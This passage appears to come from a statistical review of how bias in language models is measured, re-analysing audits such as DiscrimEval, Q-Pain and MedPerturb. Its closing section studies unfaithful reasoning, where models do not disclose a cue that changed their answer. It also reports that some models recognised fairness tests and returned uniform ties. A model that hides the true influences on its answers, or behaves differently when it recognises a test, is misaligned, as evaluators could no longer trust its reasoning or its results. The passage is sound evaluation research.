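The pairs that don't flip have no effect on *z*. An 80–40 split gives the same p-value in 10,000 pairs as in 1,000, but the net bias is 0.4 points instead of 4, so a report should give the net difference as well as the p-value. Standardised effect sizes can mislead in a similar way. *Plausible but Not Valid* points out that one common version divides the average shift by its spread across people, so a model that shifts everyone by the same tiny amount gets a large effect size.

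Researchers have to count how many flips favour each group, rather than how many answers changed in each direction after the edit. Suppose half of the original prompts describe men and half describe women, and the edit swaps them. If 80 flips favour men and 40 favour women, there will typically be 60 changes from "yes" to "no" and 60 from "no" to "yes". Anyone who only compared answers before and after the edit would conclude that there was no bias.

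McNemar's test requires no separate measurement of sampling noise, because random draws produce flips in both directions equally often. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the exact version of the test is valid with a single answer per prompt if the cases are independent.

The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using *z*. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) show in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that it is rather strict. One of their examples has 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 went into complete remission during a course of treatment and 6 lost that status. The formula above gives p = 0.033, but the exact test gives 0.053. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.035 in this example. In the 9,595 scenarios they examined, the false-positive rate of mid-p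 never exceeded the intended 5%.

McNemar's test can miss effects that go in opposite directions. If a model favours women for mortgages and men for business loans, the flips could split 60–60 overall. Simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the test has almost no power when the direction alternates from case to case, even if each effect is just as large. Testing mortgages and business loans separately would reveal the pattern, but researchers have to know which kinds of cases to separate.

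### Professors and nurses

Yang and colleagues applied a test of direction to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Then they swapped the gendered words, asked again, and compared the results with those for a matched paraphrase.

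Their regression is

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where *Δ<sub>i</sub>* is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrase. The variable *d<sub>i</sub>* is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and -1 if it made the person a man, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the remaining variation. A negative *β* means that describing someone as a woman makes "professor" less likely. Because half of the swaps go each way, *β* is unaffected if the paraphrases make "professor" slightly more likely for everyone.

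*β* was -0.49 for the 32B model and -0.52 for the 8B model, both highly significant. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase in the 32B model and 0.6 points more in the 8B model. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's *β* was still -0.55, but the difference in flipped answers was 0.3 points and no longer significant (p = 0.093).

The flips are rare because the models assign very high probability to most of their answers. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and a shift of 0.5 changes an answer only if the log-odds were within 0.5 of zero. Even if they were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 15, only about 1.3% of biographies would flip.

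This also limits the practical importance of the result. At log-odds of 15 in favour of "professor", the shift raises the chance of "nurse" from about 3 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million, but on an evenly balanced decision it would raise it by 12 percentage points. The harm the bias could do therefore depends on how many real decisions are close, which neither *β* nor its p-value measures.

The tests of amount also found a significant gender effect in the larger set of biographies, so the effect could be detected there without measuring its direction. The regression additionally showed that the models associate women with nursing, and how strongly.

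### What the DiscrimEval null establishes

In the second re-analysis, Yang and colleagues used only tests that ignore direction. The data came from DiscrimEval, which Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) built for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, an audit of Anthropic's Claude 2.0. DiscrimEval contains 70 scenarios, such as a mortgage application or a parole request, with slots for a person's age, race and gender. "Yes" is always the better outcome for that person.

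Tamkin and colleagues measured the average difference in the log-odds of "yes" between each group and a white 60-year-old man. A difference of +1.00 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 was more likely to say "yes" for women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and less likely for people over 60.

Yang and colleagues ran the same scenarios on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They changed one attribute of the white 60-year-old man at a time, which gave 14 contrasts, and compared each with a matched paraphrase on five measures. None of the 14 reached the threshold of 0.0036, which is 0.05 divided by 14, on either model. These are some of the results for the 70B model:

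| Change to the reference person | Average shift in log-odds of "yes" | Smallest p-value on the five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.00 | 0.032 |
| Native American | +0.89 | 0.089 |
| Non-binary | +0.70 | 0.161 |
| Aged 100 | -0.72 | 0.044 |
| Aged 20 | +0.06 | 0.007 |

Making the man 20 years old came closest to significance but hardly changed the average, probably because it moved individual decisions in both directions. Changing his race to Black moved the average far more but was further from significance, because none of the five measures records whether "yes" became more or less likely.

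Divergence also gives little weight to changes in decisions that are already nearly certain. A log-odds shift of +1.00 produces a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.041 when the chance of "yes" starts at 50%, but only 0.005 when it starts at 95%. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds partly to avoid this kind of ceiling effect.

Yang and colleagues explain that they left out the regression because it is less directly applicable here than in Bias-in-Bios, since each contrast compares a category with one fixed reference person. But they could have used a simpler signed test, because the estimate of *β* is the average shift when every edit goes in the same direction. They report that average without a standard error. With 70 scenarios, an average of +1.00 would differ significantly from zero if the standard deviation of the shifts were below about 4.2, or below about 2.8 after correcting for 14 contrasts.

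Even a significant average would need a comparison, because all the contrasts share the same reference prompts. If those prompts happened to get unusually low log-odds, every other group would appear to be favoured. That seems unlikely to explain the race results, because white men aged 20 to 50 differed from the reference by at most 0.10 on average. The paraphrases could also have shifted the answers in one direction. Subtracting their average shift from each group's would show how much of the +1.00 remains, and Yang and colleagues already collected the necessary log-odds.

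They used different models from the original audit and say that they do not contradict its findings about Claude 2.0. They note that each test used only 70 scenarios, and they again read the null result as "indistinguishable from the baseline". They argue that insensitive measures do not explain the null result, because the two divergences performed well in their simulations. But those simulations drew each attribute effect at random around zero, so they don't show how well the divergences detect a consistent shift in one direction.

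The null result therefore shows only that, in these 70 scenarios, changing a person's race, gender or age did not move Llama 3.1's answers detectably further than a rewording of the same length did. Whether the shifts in the answers favoured particular groups remains open, and the 70B model's averages suggest that they did.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A developer who wants to claim that a model has no meaningful gender bias can use equivalence testing, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. A non-significant difference is not enough, because it can come from too little data as well as from a small effect. In equivalence testing, researchers choose the largest effect they would consider negligible, then run two one-sided tests to rule out anything larger in the positive and negative directions. If both tests are significant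 at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any effect is negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

For the loan decisions, the standard error of the net bias is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose a regulator treats differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible.

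| Pairs | Flips favouring men and women | Net bias, with 90% interval | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 and 6 | 0 (-5.7 to 5.7) | No | No |
| 1,000 | 60 and 60 | 0 (-1.8 to 1.8) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 80 and 40 | 4.0 (2.2 to 5.8) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 80 and 40 | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows have the same flip rate and even split, but a test with only 100 pairs can't rule out a bias of 5 points. In the last row, the bias is real but negligible by the regulator's standard. With a limit of 1 point instead of 2, the second row would also be inconclusive.

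The DiscrimEval result for Black applicants on the 70B model would fail such a test with any reasonable limit. A limit of 0.2 log-odds, for example, corresponds to about 5 percentage points on an evenly balanced decision. The observed average is +1.00, so its confidence interval can't fit between -0.2 and +0.2.

The choice of limits largely determines what an equivalence test can show. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases them on the smallest effect worth caring about. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares a model's bias score with those of other models and bases the limit on how much those other models vary. That identifies unusual models, but if the other models differ widely, a large bias can count as acceptable. Setting the limit equal to a model's own noise floor would create a similar problem, because it would allow the most bias in the most unstable models. The limit should depend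 on the harm a difference would cause, and researchers should choose it before they see the results.

### When a consistent direction comes from the wording

A bias shift specific to one template pushes every pair in a test in the same direction, so it can produce an 80–40 split and a tiny p-value. McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent and does not account for the choice of template, so it does not protect against a reversal like the one in Seshadri and colleagues' logical-inference test.

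Harmless edits can also have a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 50 cases about pain treatment from the Q-Pain dataset. Each of their 28 sets of matched paraphrases significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment, although only 18 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding "This patient record has been reviewed." significantly changed that probability for all eight demographic groups tested. A signed test that compared only the original and edited prompts would have shown an apparent bias for or against patients whose records had been reviewed.

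In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male and female versions listed the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, although the direction varied between individual résumés. Because the descriptions also differed, the gap cannot be attributed to name, title and pronouns alone.

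To separate the causes, they recombined the names and descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which an employer could reasonably read as information about the job.

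DiscrimEval is better protected against this problem. Its 70 scenarios have different texts, so a shift specific to one of them has little effect on the average. Tamkin and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the scenarios in six other ways, including as bulleted lists, in emotional language and with typing errors. Emotional language made the differences between groups larger and formal bulleted lists made them smaller, but their direction largely stayed the same. When the scenarios indicated race and gender through names instead of explicit labels, the differences were much smaller but still favoured the same groups, though the result for Black people was no longer significant.

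The Bias-in-Bios result has less of this protection. The biographies varied, and two models and two harmless comparison edits gave similar values of *β*, but every prompt asked the same question with the same two options. The tiny p-value makes chance variation between biographies an implausible explanation for the result, but only testing more templates could show whether *β* would still be about -0.5 with a differently worded question.

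### Which comparison fits which claim

The right comparison depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A gender edit changes answers more than ordinary rewording does | Flip rate or divergence against a matched paraphrase |
| With this template, the model favours men | McNemar's test or the average shift in log-odds, with the sign kept |
| The model favours men with other reasonable templates too | The same signed difference across many templates, with an error estimate that includes variation between them |
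| The model responds to gender, not just to particular words | Signed differences for several ways of expressing gender, minus the average shift from paraphrases |
| Any bias is too small to matter | An equivalence test on the signed difference, with limits chosen in advance |

One of the first two claims can be true of a model while the other is false. A gender edit may change no more answers than a paraphrase and still disadvantage women, as in the loan example with the signs reversed. It may also change far more answers than a paraphrase but leave approval rates equal. Researchers can test both claims on the same runs if they record each answer's direction and the group described in the prompt.

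## Which demographic effects exceed the noise floor

When researchers have compared a change of race or gender with a harmless edit, the demographic change has usually not had a clearly larger effect. The clearest exception so far is the association between women and nursing in the Bias-in-Bios biographies. But many of the null results come from tests too small to detect a moderate bias, and some come from tests that use a weak signal of race or a measure that ignores the direction of the effect.

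### Triage questions in MedPerturb

MedPerturb contains 100 short patient descriptions. Some are GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients, and the rest are health questions posted on Reddit. Three yes-or-no questions cover managing at home, going to a clinic or emergency department, and needing tests or a referral. Four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hesitant words or add expressive language. The dataset's creators reported that these edits influenced models more than they influenced human experts.

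Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, though chance alone would produce about 0.5. All five involved the expressive-language edit on the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, this edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. It also shifted the answer probabilities more on that question and on the one about going to a clinic. Some paraphrases changed fewer tokens than their matched edits, but half reached at least 97% of the target number, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain most of the excess.

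On both models, the gender swap flipped at most one more answer in 100 than the paraphrase did. Removing gender flipped as many answers as the paraphrase or slightly fewer. Neither edit had a larger effect than adding the fixed sentence about a family member, which is an easier comparison to pass.

But a small gender effect would not have shown up in these flip counts. Suppose ten of the 100 descriptions flip after exactly one of the two edits. The standard error of the difference is then about 3 points, and the gender swap's flip rate would have to be roughly 8 points higher to pass the corrected threshold. Some paraphrases may also have changed the clinical picture. On the 70B model, adding hesitant words flipped answers to the clinic question at a rate ten points lower than paraphrasing did, even though many paraphrases changed less text.

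Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects that exceeded the noise from repeated runs. These include every combination with hesitant or expressive language, plus the gender swap on the 70B model for two of the three questions. Only 2 of the 14 also exceeded the effect of the paraphrase. The larger model therefore responds to gender words, but not detectably more than to other words. Even that finding depends on few patients, because at most 21 of the 100 descriptions produced any disagreement among the 20 answers that the 70B model gave to the original and gender-swapped versions. Yang and colleagues do not try to determine how much of the drop from 14 to 2 is due to differences in how the two tests are structured.

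Failing to exceed repeat-run noise, as the gender swap did on the 8B model, is weak evidence of no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why for a yes-or-no answer that the model gives once to each version of a prompt. If the probabilities of "yes" are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the expected flip rate is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_1(1-p_1) + 2p_2(1-p_2)\right] + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

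The first term on the right is the average noise floor of the two versions, and the effect adds only its square. If changing a patient's gender lowers the chance of an opioid from 60% to 50%, the expected flip rate is 50% and the average floor is 49%, so a ten-point disadvantage adds only one point to the flip rate. In the clinical agent that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied most closely, the floor ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled substance. A one-point excess would be hard to see above the higher floor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence that Yang and colleagues used has a similar weakness, since it also grows roughly with the square of a small shift.

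### Q-Pain, from GPT-2 to newer models

Q-Pain's 50 cases have slots for race, gender and name. Four races and two genders make eight identities and 28 pairs. The original 2021 study found that GPT-2 Large refused pain treatment to some groups more than others, and to Asian men most of all. When Yang and colleagues reran the test, 5 of the 28 group differences were significant after correction, compared with 7 in the original. In the largest, the average probability of refusal was 2.9 percentage points higher for Asian men than for Hispanic men.

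Paraphrasing also had a significant effect for 18 of the 28 pairs, including four of the five with a significant group difference. Yang and colleagues say this casts doubt on whether race caused those differences. But a significant paraphrase effect doesn't by itself cancel a group effect. Suppose the model refuses 30% of Hispanic men and 33% of Asian men, and a paraphrase raises both figures by four points. The paraphrase effect is larger than the three-point gap between the groups, but the gap is unchanged. If the paraphrase raised only the figure for Hispanic men, to 34%, the gap would reverse.

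The Q-Pain test can't distinguish these cases, because it paraphrased only one group's prompts in each pair and compared them with that same group's originals. A better check would be to paraphrase both groups' prompts in the same way and see whether the gap remains. Three of the five significant differences show Asian men faring worse, but that repetition doesn't help much, because all three comparisons use the same 50 prompts about Asian men. A quirk of those prompts, such as the names, would affect all three.

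A follow-up by Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the change as well as its size. They changed White men to Black or Asian men in the prompts, then subtracted the log-odds of treatment for a paraphrase of the White man's prompt from the log-odds for the changed prompt. None of the six comparisons, across GPT-2 Large, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, showed a significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men. On GPT-2 Large, Asian men were significantly worse off when the baseline was a fixed sentence (-0.087), but the difference almost vanished when it was the paraphrase (-0.004).

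These tests could detect a difference in only one direction. For Black men on GPT-2, the difference from the paraphrase was +0.117, with a p-value of 0.999. A two-sided test would have given about 0.002, a significant result in favour of Black men. The difference from the fixed sentence was only +0.034, so much of the +0.117 may come from how paraphrasing changed the White men's prompts. Paraphrasing one group's prompts can therefore create a gap as well as hide one.

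The results for the newer models are also imprecise. For Black men on Qwen3-8B, the estimate was +0.225, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about -0.5 to +0.9. A shift of -0.5 would lower a 50% chance of treatment to about 38%.

Young and Matthews tested a much wider range of models on the same 50 cases and six of their own. They ran 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the same random seed for each comparison with the White man, and measured how often the models changed their answers on a rerun. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests across the whole study. A few were significant when they corrected for the tests on one model at a time, and those favoured Black patients.

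The null result for pain severity is precise. Equivalence tests put every difference within one point on a scale of 0 to 10, and 237 of the 238 comparisons on Q-Pain within a quarter of a point. The findings on opioid decisions are less certain, because Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in an earlier part of the work, which used four open models and six cases. All the results come from a single prompt format, so they include any bias shift specific to that template. The choice of system made far more difference than the patient's identity did. The White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

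### Hiring, lending and triage with known controls

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a result from a benchmark on charitable aid would hold elsewhere. In that benchmark, models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and built checks on the method into the audit.

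The study presented each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases under 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications at once.

Models asked to rank four copies of one application under names of different races declared a tie every time. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the requests were for, the models described both kinds as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models may have declared ties because the content was identical or because they recognised a test. Either way, the ties don't show how a model treats applicants who differ in other ways.

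For the main ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of four quality levels. Each race appeared equally often at each level and in each list position. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of these requests mentioned fairness or bias.

They added two controls. In the placebo rankings, all four names shared a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to made-up groups, so any difference between the groups would be a false positive. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis would find them. It recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. The estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero. At this sample size, the method can detect the larger disparities but can't reliably detect the smallest ones.

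The 36 planned tests covered four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's) in each combination of three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black names still raised the average rating by 0.047 points in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and by 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending result has a p-value of about 0.0025, which would be convincing for a single test, but the only significant result among 36 tests would need a p-value below about 0.0014.

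Vohra and Ravikiran describe the hiring advantage as below the correction threshold rather than as zero. The advantage had little practical effect, since the gap in shortlisting rates was only 0.2 percentage points. It may also depend on the models' settings. In two of the models, the rating advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 when reasoning was on.

Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't show that position matters more. Each race came first equally often, which kept the position effect out of the racial comparisons. In an audit that always listed White applicants first, the position effect would look like racial bias.

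### An effect of wording that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the rating instruction in two ways and reran part of the hiring test. With one of the new wordings, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. This gap was about seven times as large as the original and in the opposite direction, so a harmless rewording seemed to have reversed the bias.

This happened because the researchers, to save requests, had paired each application with only some of the names, and Black names happened to get weaker applications. Under the original instruction, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two instructions on the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap fell to -0.01, with an interval from -0.07 to +0.06. They then reran the test with the same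 mix of applications for each group, and the effect was +0.01.

Any test of wording noise can go wrong in this way if the two wordings, or the two groups, don't get the same items. Chataigner and colleagues had a related problem because discarding faulty paraphrases left different questions in each version. The corrected result also shows that wording noise is not always large, since these two rewordings left the racial gap in hiring ratings almost unchanged. However, two rewordings in one domain can't show how much others would change the gap.

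### What the equivalence bounds exclude

Before running their equivalence tests, Vohra and Ravikiran set the limits to match the differences in the charitable-aid benchmark, which were 0.090 rating points in favour of Black applicants and 0.067 rank positions against Asian applicants. The table shows whether the results for Black and White names rule out differences that large.

| Test | Result | Published size ruled out? |
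|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | Any difference is at most 0.084 points | Yes, narrowly |
| Rating, lending | 95% interval ends at 0.074 points | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 95% interval ends at 0.021 points | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring, first sample | Any difference is at most 0.174 positions | No |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged sample | Any difference is at most 0.052 positions | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | Smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.132 positions | No |
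| Ranking, triage | Smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.232 positions | No |

They disclose that they enlarged the hiring sample after seeing that the first one was inconclusive. In lending and triage, the audit could have missed a ranking penalty of the published size. In hiring, a rating advantage of 0.08 points, nearly the published size, also remains possible. The bound on hiring rankings does not directly rule out the benchmark's ranking penalty in hiring, because the bound applies to Black and White names and the penalty concerned Asian applicants.

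The bounds also don't account for variation between runs, and each domain had only 12 profiles. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original charitable-aid prompts on their five models, both differences were in the same direction as the published result, but both intervals included zero. The original finding may therefore depend on something in the charity materials, or it may have been partly due to chance.

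### Different signals of the same group

Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names. A model might respond differently to an explicit label or a dialect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. In each prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether the way they were treated is illegal. The right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender.

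The researchers signalled race by giving the user's first name, stating the user's race, putting an earlier conversation with a Black or White person before the question, or translating the question into African American English. They used three lists of names and two collections of conversations, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a signal of race shifted the model's answer, then compared these shifts across signals. Shifts from the Black and White versions of the same signal had an average correlation of 0.98, while shifts from different signals of the same race had an average correlation of 0.66. The answers therefore depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed.

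The direction of the measured bias often depended on which demographic signal was used. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight out of nine. An audit using a single signal would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction of the difference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Most differences were small. On legal questions, for example, GPT-5.2's rate of "yes" answers for Black users ranged from 4% below the rate for White users to 2% above it, depending on the signal.

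Random variation between runs does not explain the differences between signals. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on a smaller set of prompts, with seven signals and with no signal.

| Task | Largest standard deviation between runs | Range of averages across the eight conditions | Range divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, share of "yes" | 1.3 points | 72.1% to 92.3% | 16 |
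| Law, share of "yes" | 2.1 points | 27.0% to 38.3% | 5 |
| Salary | $676 | $81,700 to $93,600 | 18 |

The ratios of 5 to 18 measure how much the average answer depends on the type of signal, not how large the gap between Black and White users is relative to the noise. A range is usually larger than a standard deviation. Eight averages that differed only by chance would span about 2.8 standard deviations, and even the smallest ratio in the table is well above that.

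Repeated runs are the weakest available comparison, and the signals change much more than the user's apparent race. Adding an earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288. The researchers compared the dialect version with the same question in standard English, so the difference attributed to race includes the effect of rewording the question. A matched paraphrase, or an unrelated conversation of the same length, would show how much of the spread comes from the text alone.

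The signals also differ in strength. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of users explicitly described as Black in the prompt, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of users with typically Black first names, depending on the list of names. The lowest figure came from names in the database that Vohra and Ravikiran used. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models associated the names with a race, so a weak signal could explain part of their null result.

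A model can treat groups differently without identifying a user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers to that dialect and to standard English differed more than those of the other two models.

### A persona test with a large effect

Some demographic edits have far larger effects than harmless ones. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer survey questions about values while posing as an American with a given gender, education, place of residence and marital status. They compared changing whether the person had a college education with two edits that should not matter. One changed "Respondent A" to "Respondent B", and the other changed the first letter of the person's name from A to B. They tested each edit on 14,826 pairs of prompts.

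They measured the change with the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability has to move along an ordered answer scale and how far. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it treats a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree" as larger than a move from "agree" to "neutral".

| Edit | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Education | 0.0944 |
| Respondent's letter | 0.0155 |
| Initial of the name | 0.0124 |

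Changing the education level shifted the answers about six times as much as changing the respondent's letter. The ratio was similar whether the prompt gave only the respondent's education or all four attributes, although the education effect was about 30% smaller with all four.

Edit size alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The harmless edits changed a single letter, so the education edit may have been somewhat larger, and larger edits tend to shift answers more. But when Yang and colleagues paraphrased the MedPerturb descriptions, the same model's flip rate only a little more than doubled between the smallest paraphrases and the largest.

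The prompt told the model to choose answers that reflected the person described, so the model had to take education into account, and the result is not evidence of bias. A large shift also doesn't show that the model portrays graduates accurately, because the earth mover's distance ignores direction. Luo and colleagues designed their training method partly because models exaggerate, understate or reverse the differences between groups found in real surveys.

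### Why the results differ

These tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Models | Sample | Edit | Compared with | Did the effect exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 100 descriptions | Gender | Matched paraphrase | No |
| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 100 descriptions | Expressive language | Matched paraphrase | On the 8B model only |
| Q-Pain, rerun | GPT-2 Large | 50 cases | Race and gender | Paraphrase of one group's prompts | Unclear |
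| Q-Pain, newer models | 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters | 50 cases | Race and sex | Repeated runs | None detected |
| Hiring, lending and triage | Five large models | 36 profiles under 40 names | Name | Placebo groups, planted disparities and published effects | None survived correction |
| Advice to users | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 | 14.8 million prompts | Type of racial signal | Repeated runs | Yes |
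| Survey personas | Llama 3.1 8B | 14,826 pairs | Education | Respondent's letter and name initial | Yes |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable gender effect in MedPerturb but a large education effect in the persona test. Expressive language had a detectable effect only on the smaller Llama model, whereas in the MedQA test a gender swap had a larger effect than a paraphrase only on the larger model.

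The size of a demographic effect depends on the task. The largest effect comes from the only test in which the prompt instructed the model to use the attribute. In the medical tests and the hiring audit, race and gender were irrelevant to the right answer, and any effect they had was small compared with the effects of other changes to the text.

Whether an effect exceeds the noise floor also depends on how the floor is measured. The result for advice to users was compared only with repeated runs, and in MedPerturb most of the effects that exceeded the variation between repeated runs did not exceed the variation from paraphrasing. The differences between racial signals are too large to be chance, but some may be no larger than the effect of rewriting the prompt in other ways.

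Sample size and the choice of measure also affect which effects a test can detect. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on both Bias-in-Bios and Q-Pain. With 4,472 biographies and a signed measure, they detected a shift of about half a unit of log-odds against women. With only 50 pain cases, the interval for Black men extended to a disadvantage of almost the same size. The model may well treat pain patients equally, but the test could have missed a bias as strong as the one in the biographies.

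## Chance answer changes in tests that add a cue

Chance answer changes also distort the cue test, which counts a model's reasoning as unfaithful if it does not mention a cue that appears to have changed the answer.

### The test and its background rate

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the standard version of this test on multiple-choice exam questions, with cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When an answer switched to D, they used GPT-4o to check whether the reasoning described the cue as an influence on the answer. Repeating the cue did not count, and neither did a statement that the model would have picked D anyway.

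With the professor cue, the verbalisation rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

These rates include every switch, whether or not the cue caused it. To measure how often answers change without a cue, Chua and Evans put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of each question. Between 1.1% and 4.2% of answers changed, depending on the model, even at temperature zero. This background rate includes wording noise as well as sampling noise, because the phrase changes the prompt. For comparison, the reasoning models switched to the cued answer on about 10% to 30% of questions with most of the cues.

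### Correcting for chance switches

Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model switches to the cued answer, and *b* the share on which it would have switched to that answer anyway. Chance then accounts for *b*/*s* of the switches. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the cue, the observed verbalisation rate is

$$V_{\text{observed}} = V_{\text{true}}\left(1 - \frac{b}{s}\right)$$

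and dividing the observed rate by the bracket gives the true one.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the cued answer on 100 of them, and mentions the cue in 59 of those 100. Suppose also that 5% of its answers change without a cue. If those 50 changes are spread evenly over the three other options, about 17 should be to the cued answer. The cue then caused only about 83 of the switches, and the true rate of mentioning it is 59 out of 83, or 71%. About 17 of the 41 responses that the test counts as unfaithful were switches that the cue didn't cause.

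With a background rate of 1% and a cue that works on 30% of questions, the same correction moves 59% only to 60%.

The table applies the correction to three of Chua and Evans's results, first assuming that a third of background changes are to the cued answer, then assuming that all of them are. QwQ-32B-Preview is another reasoning model.

| Model and cue | Switches to cued answer | Background changes | Observed rate | Corrected, a third | Corrected, all |
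|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, professor | 18.7% | 1.3% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, professor | 15.3% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, "Are you sure?" | 7.2% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Noise can't explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models. To bring V3's rate up to 59%, about 89% of its switches would have to be accidental. V3 would then be switching to the cued answer by chance on 13.6% of questions, more than three times its entire background rate.

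The correction matters more for weak cues. In the "Are you sure?" test, the user tells the model that its answer seems wrong but does not suggest another. Any new answer presumably counts as a switch, so the last column applies. More than half of QwQ's switches could be due to chance, and the corrected rate is over twice the observed one, though still low. The neutral phrase may also underestimate the background rate here, because it does not ask the model to answer a second time.

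Another cue inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. Gemini's reasoning model switched to that answer on 2.2% of questions, against a background rate of 1.4%. Its verbalisation rate was 0%, and correcting for chance switches cannot raise it. But between a fifth and two-thirds of those few switches may have been accidental, so the 0% rate is weak evidence that the model hides this cue's influence.

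### When chance switches mention the cue

The correction assumes that a model that switches answers by chance never attributes the switch to the cue in its reasoning. But the cue is still in the prompt, so a model that would have chosen D anyway may write that it is following the professor.

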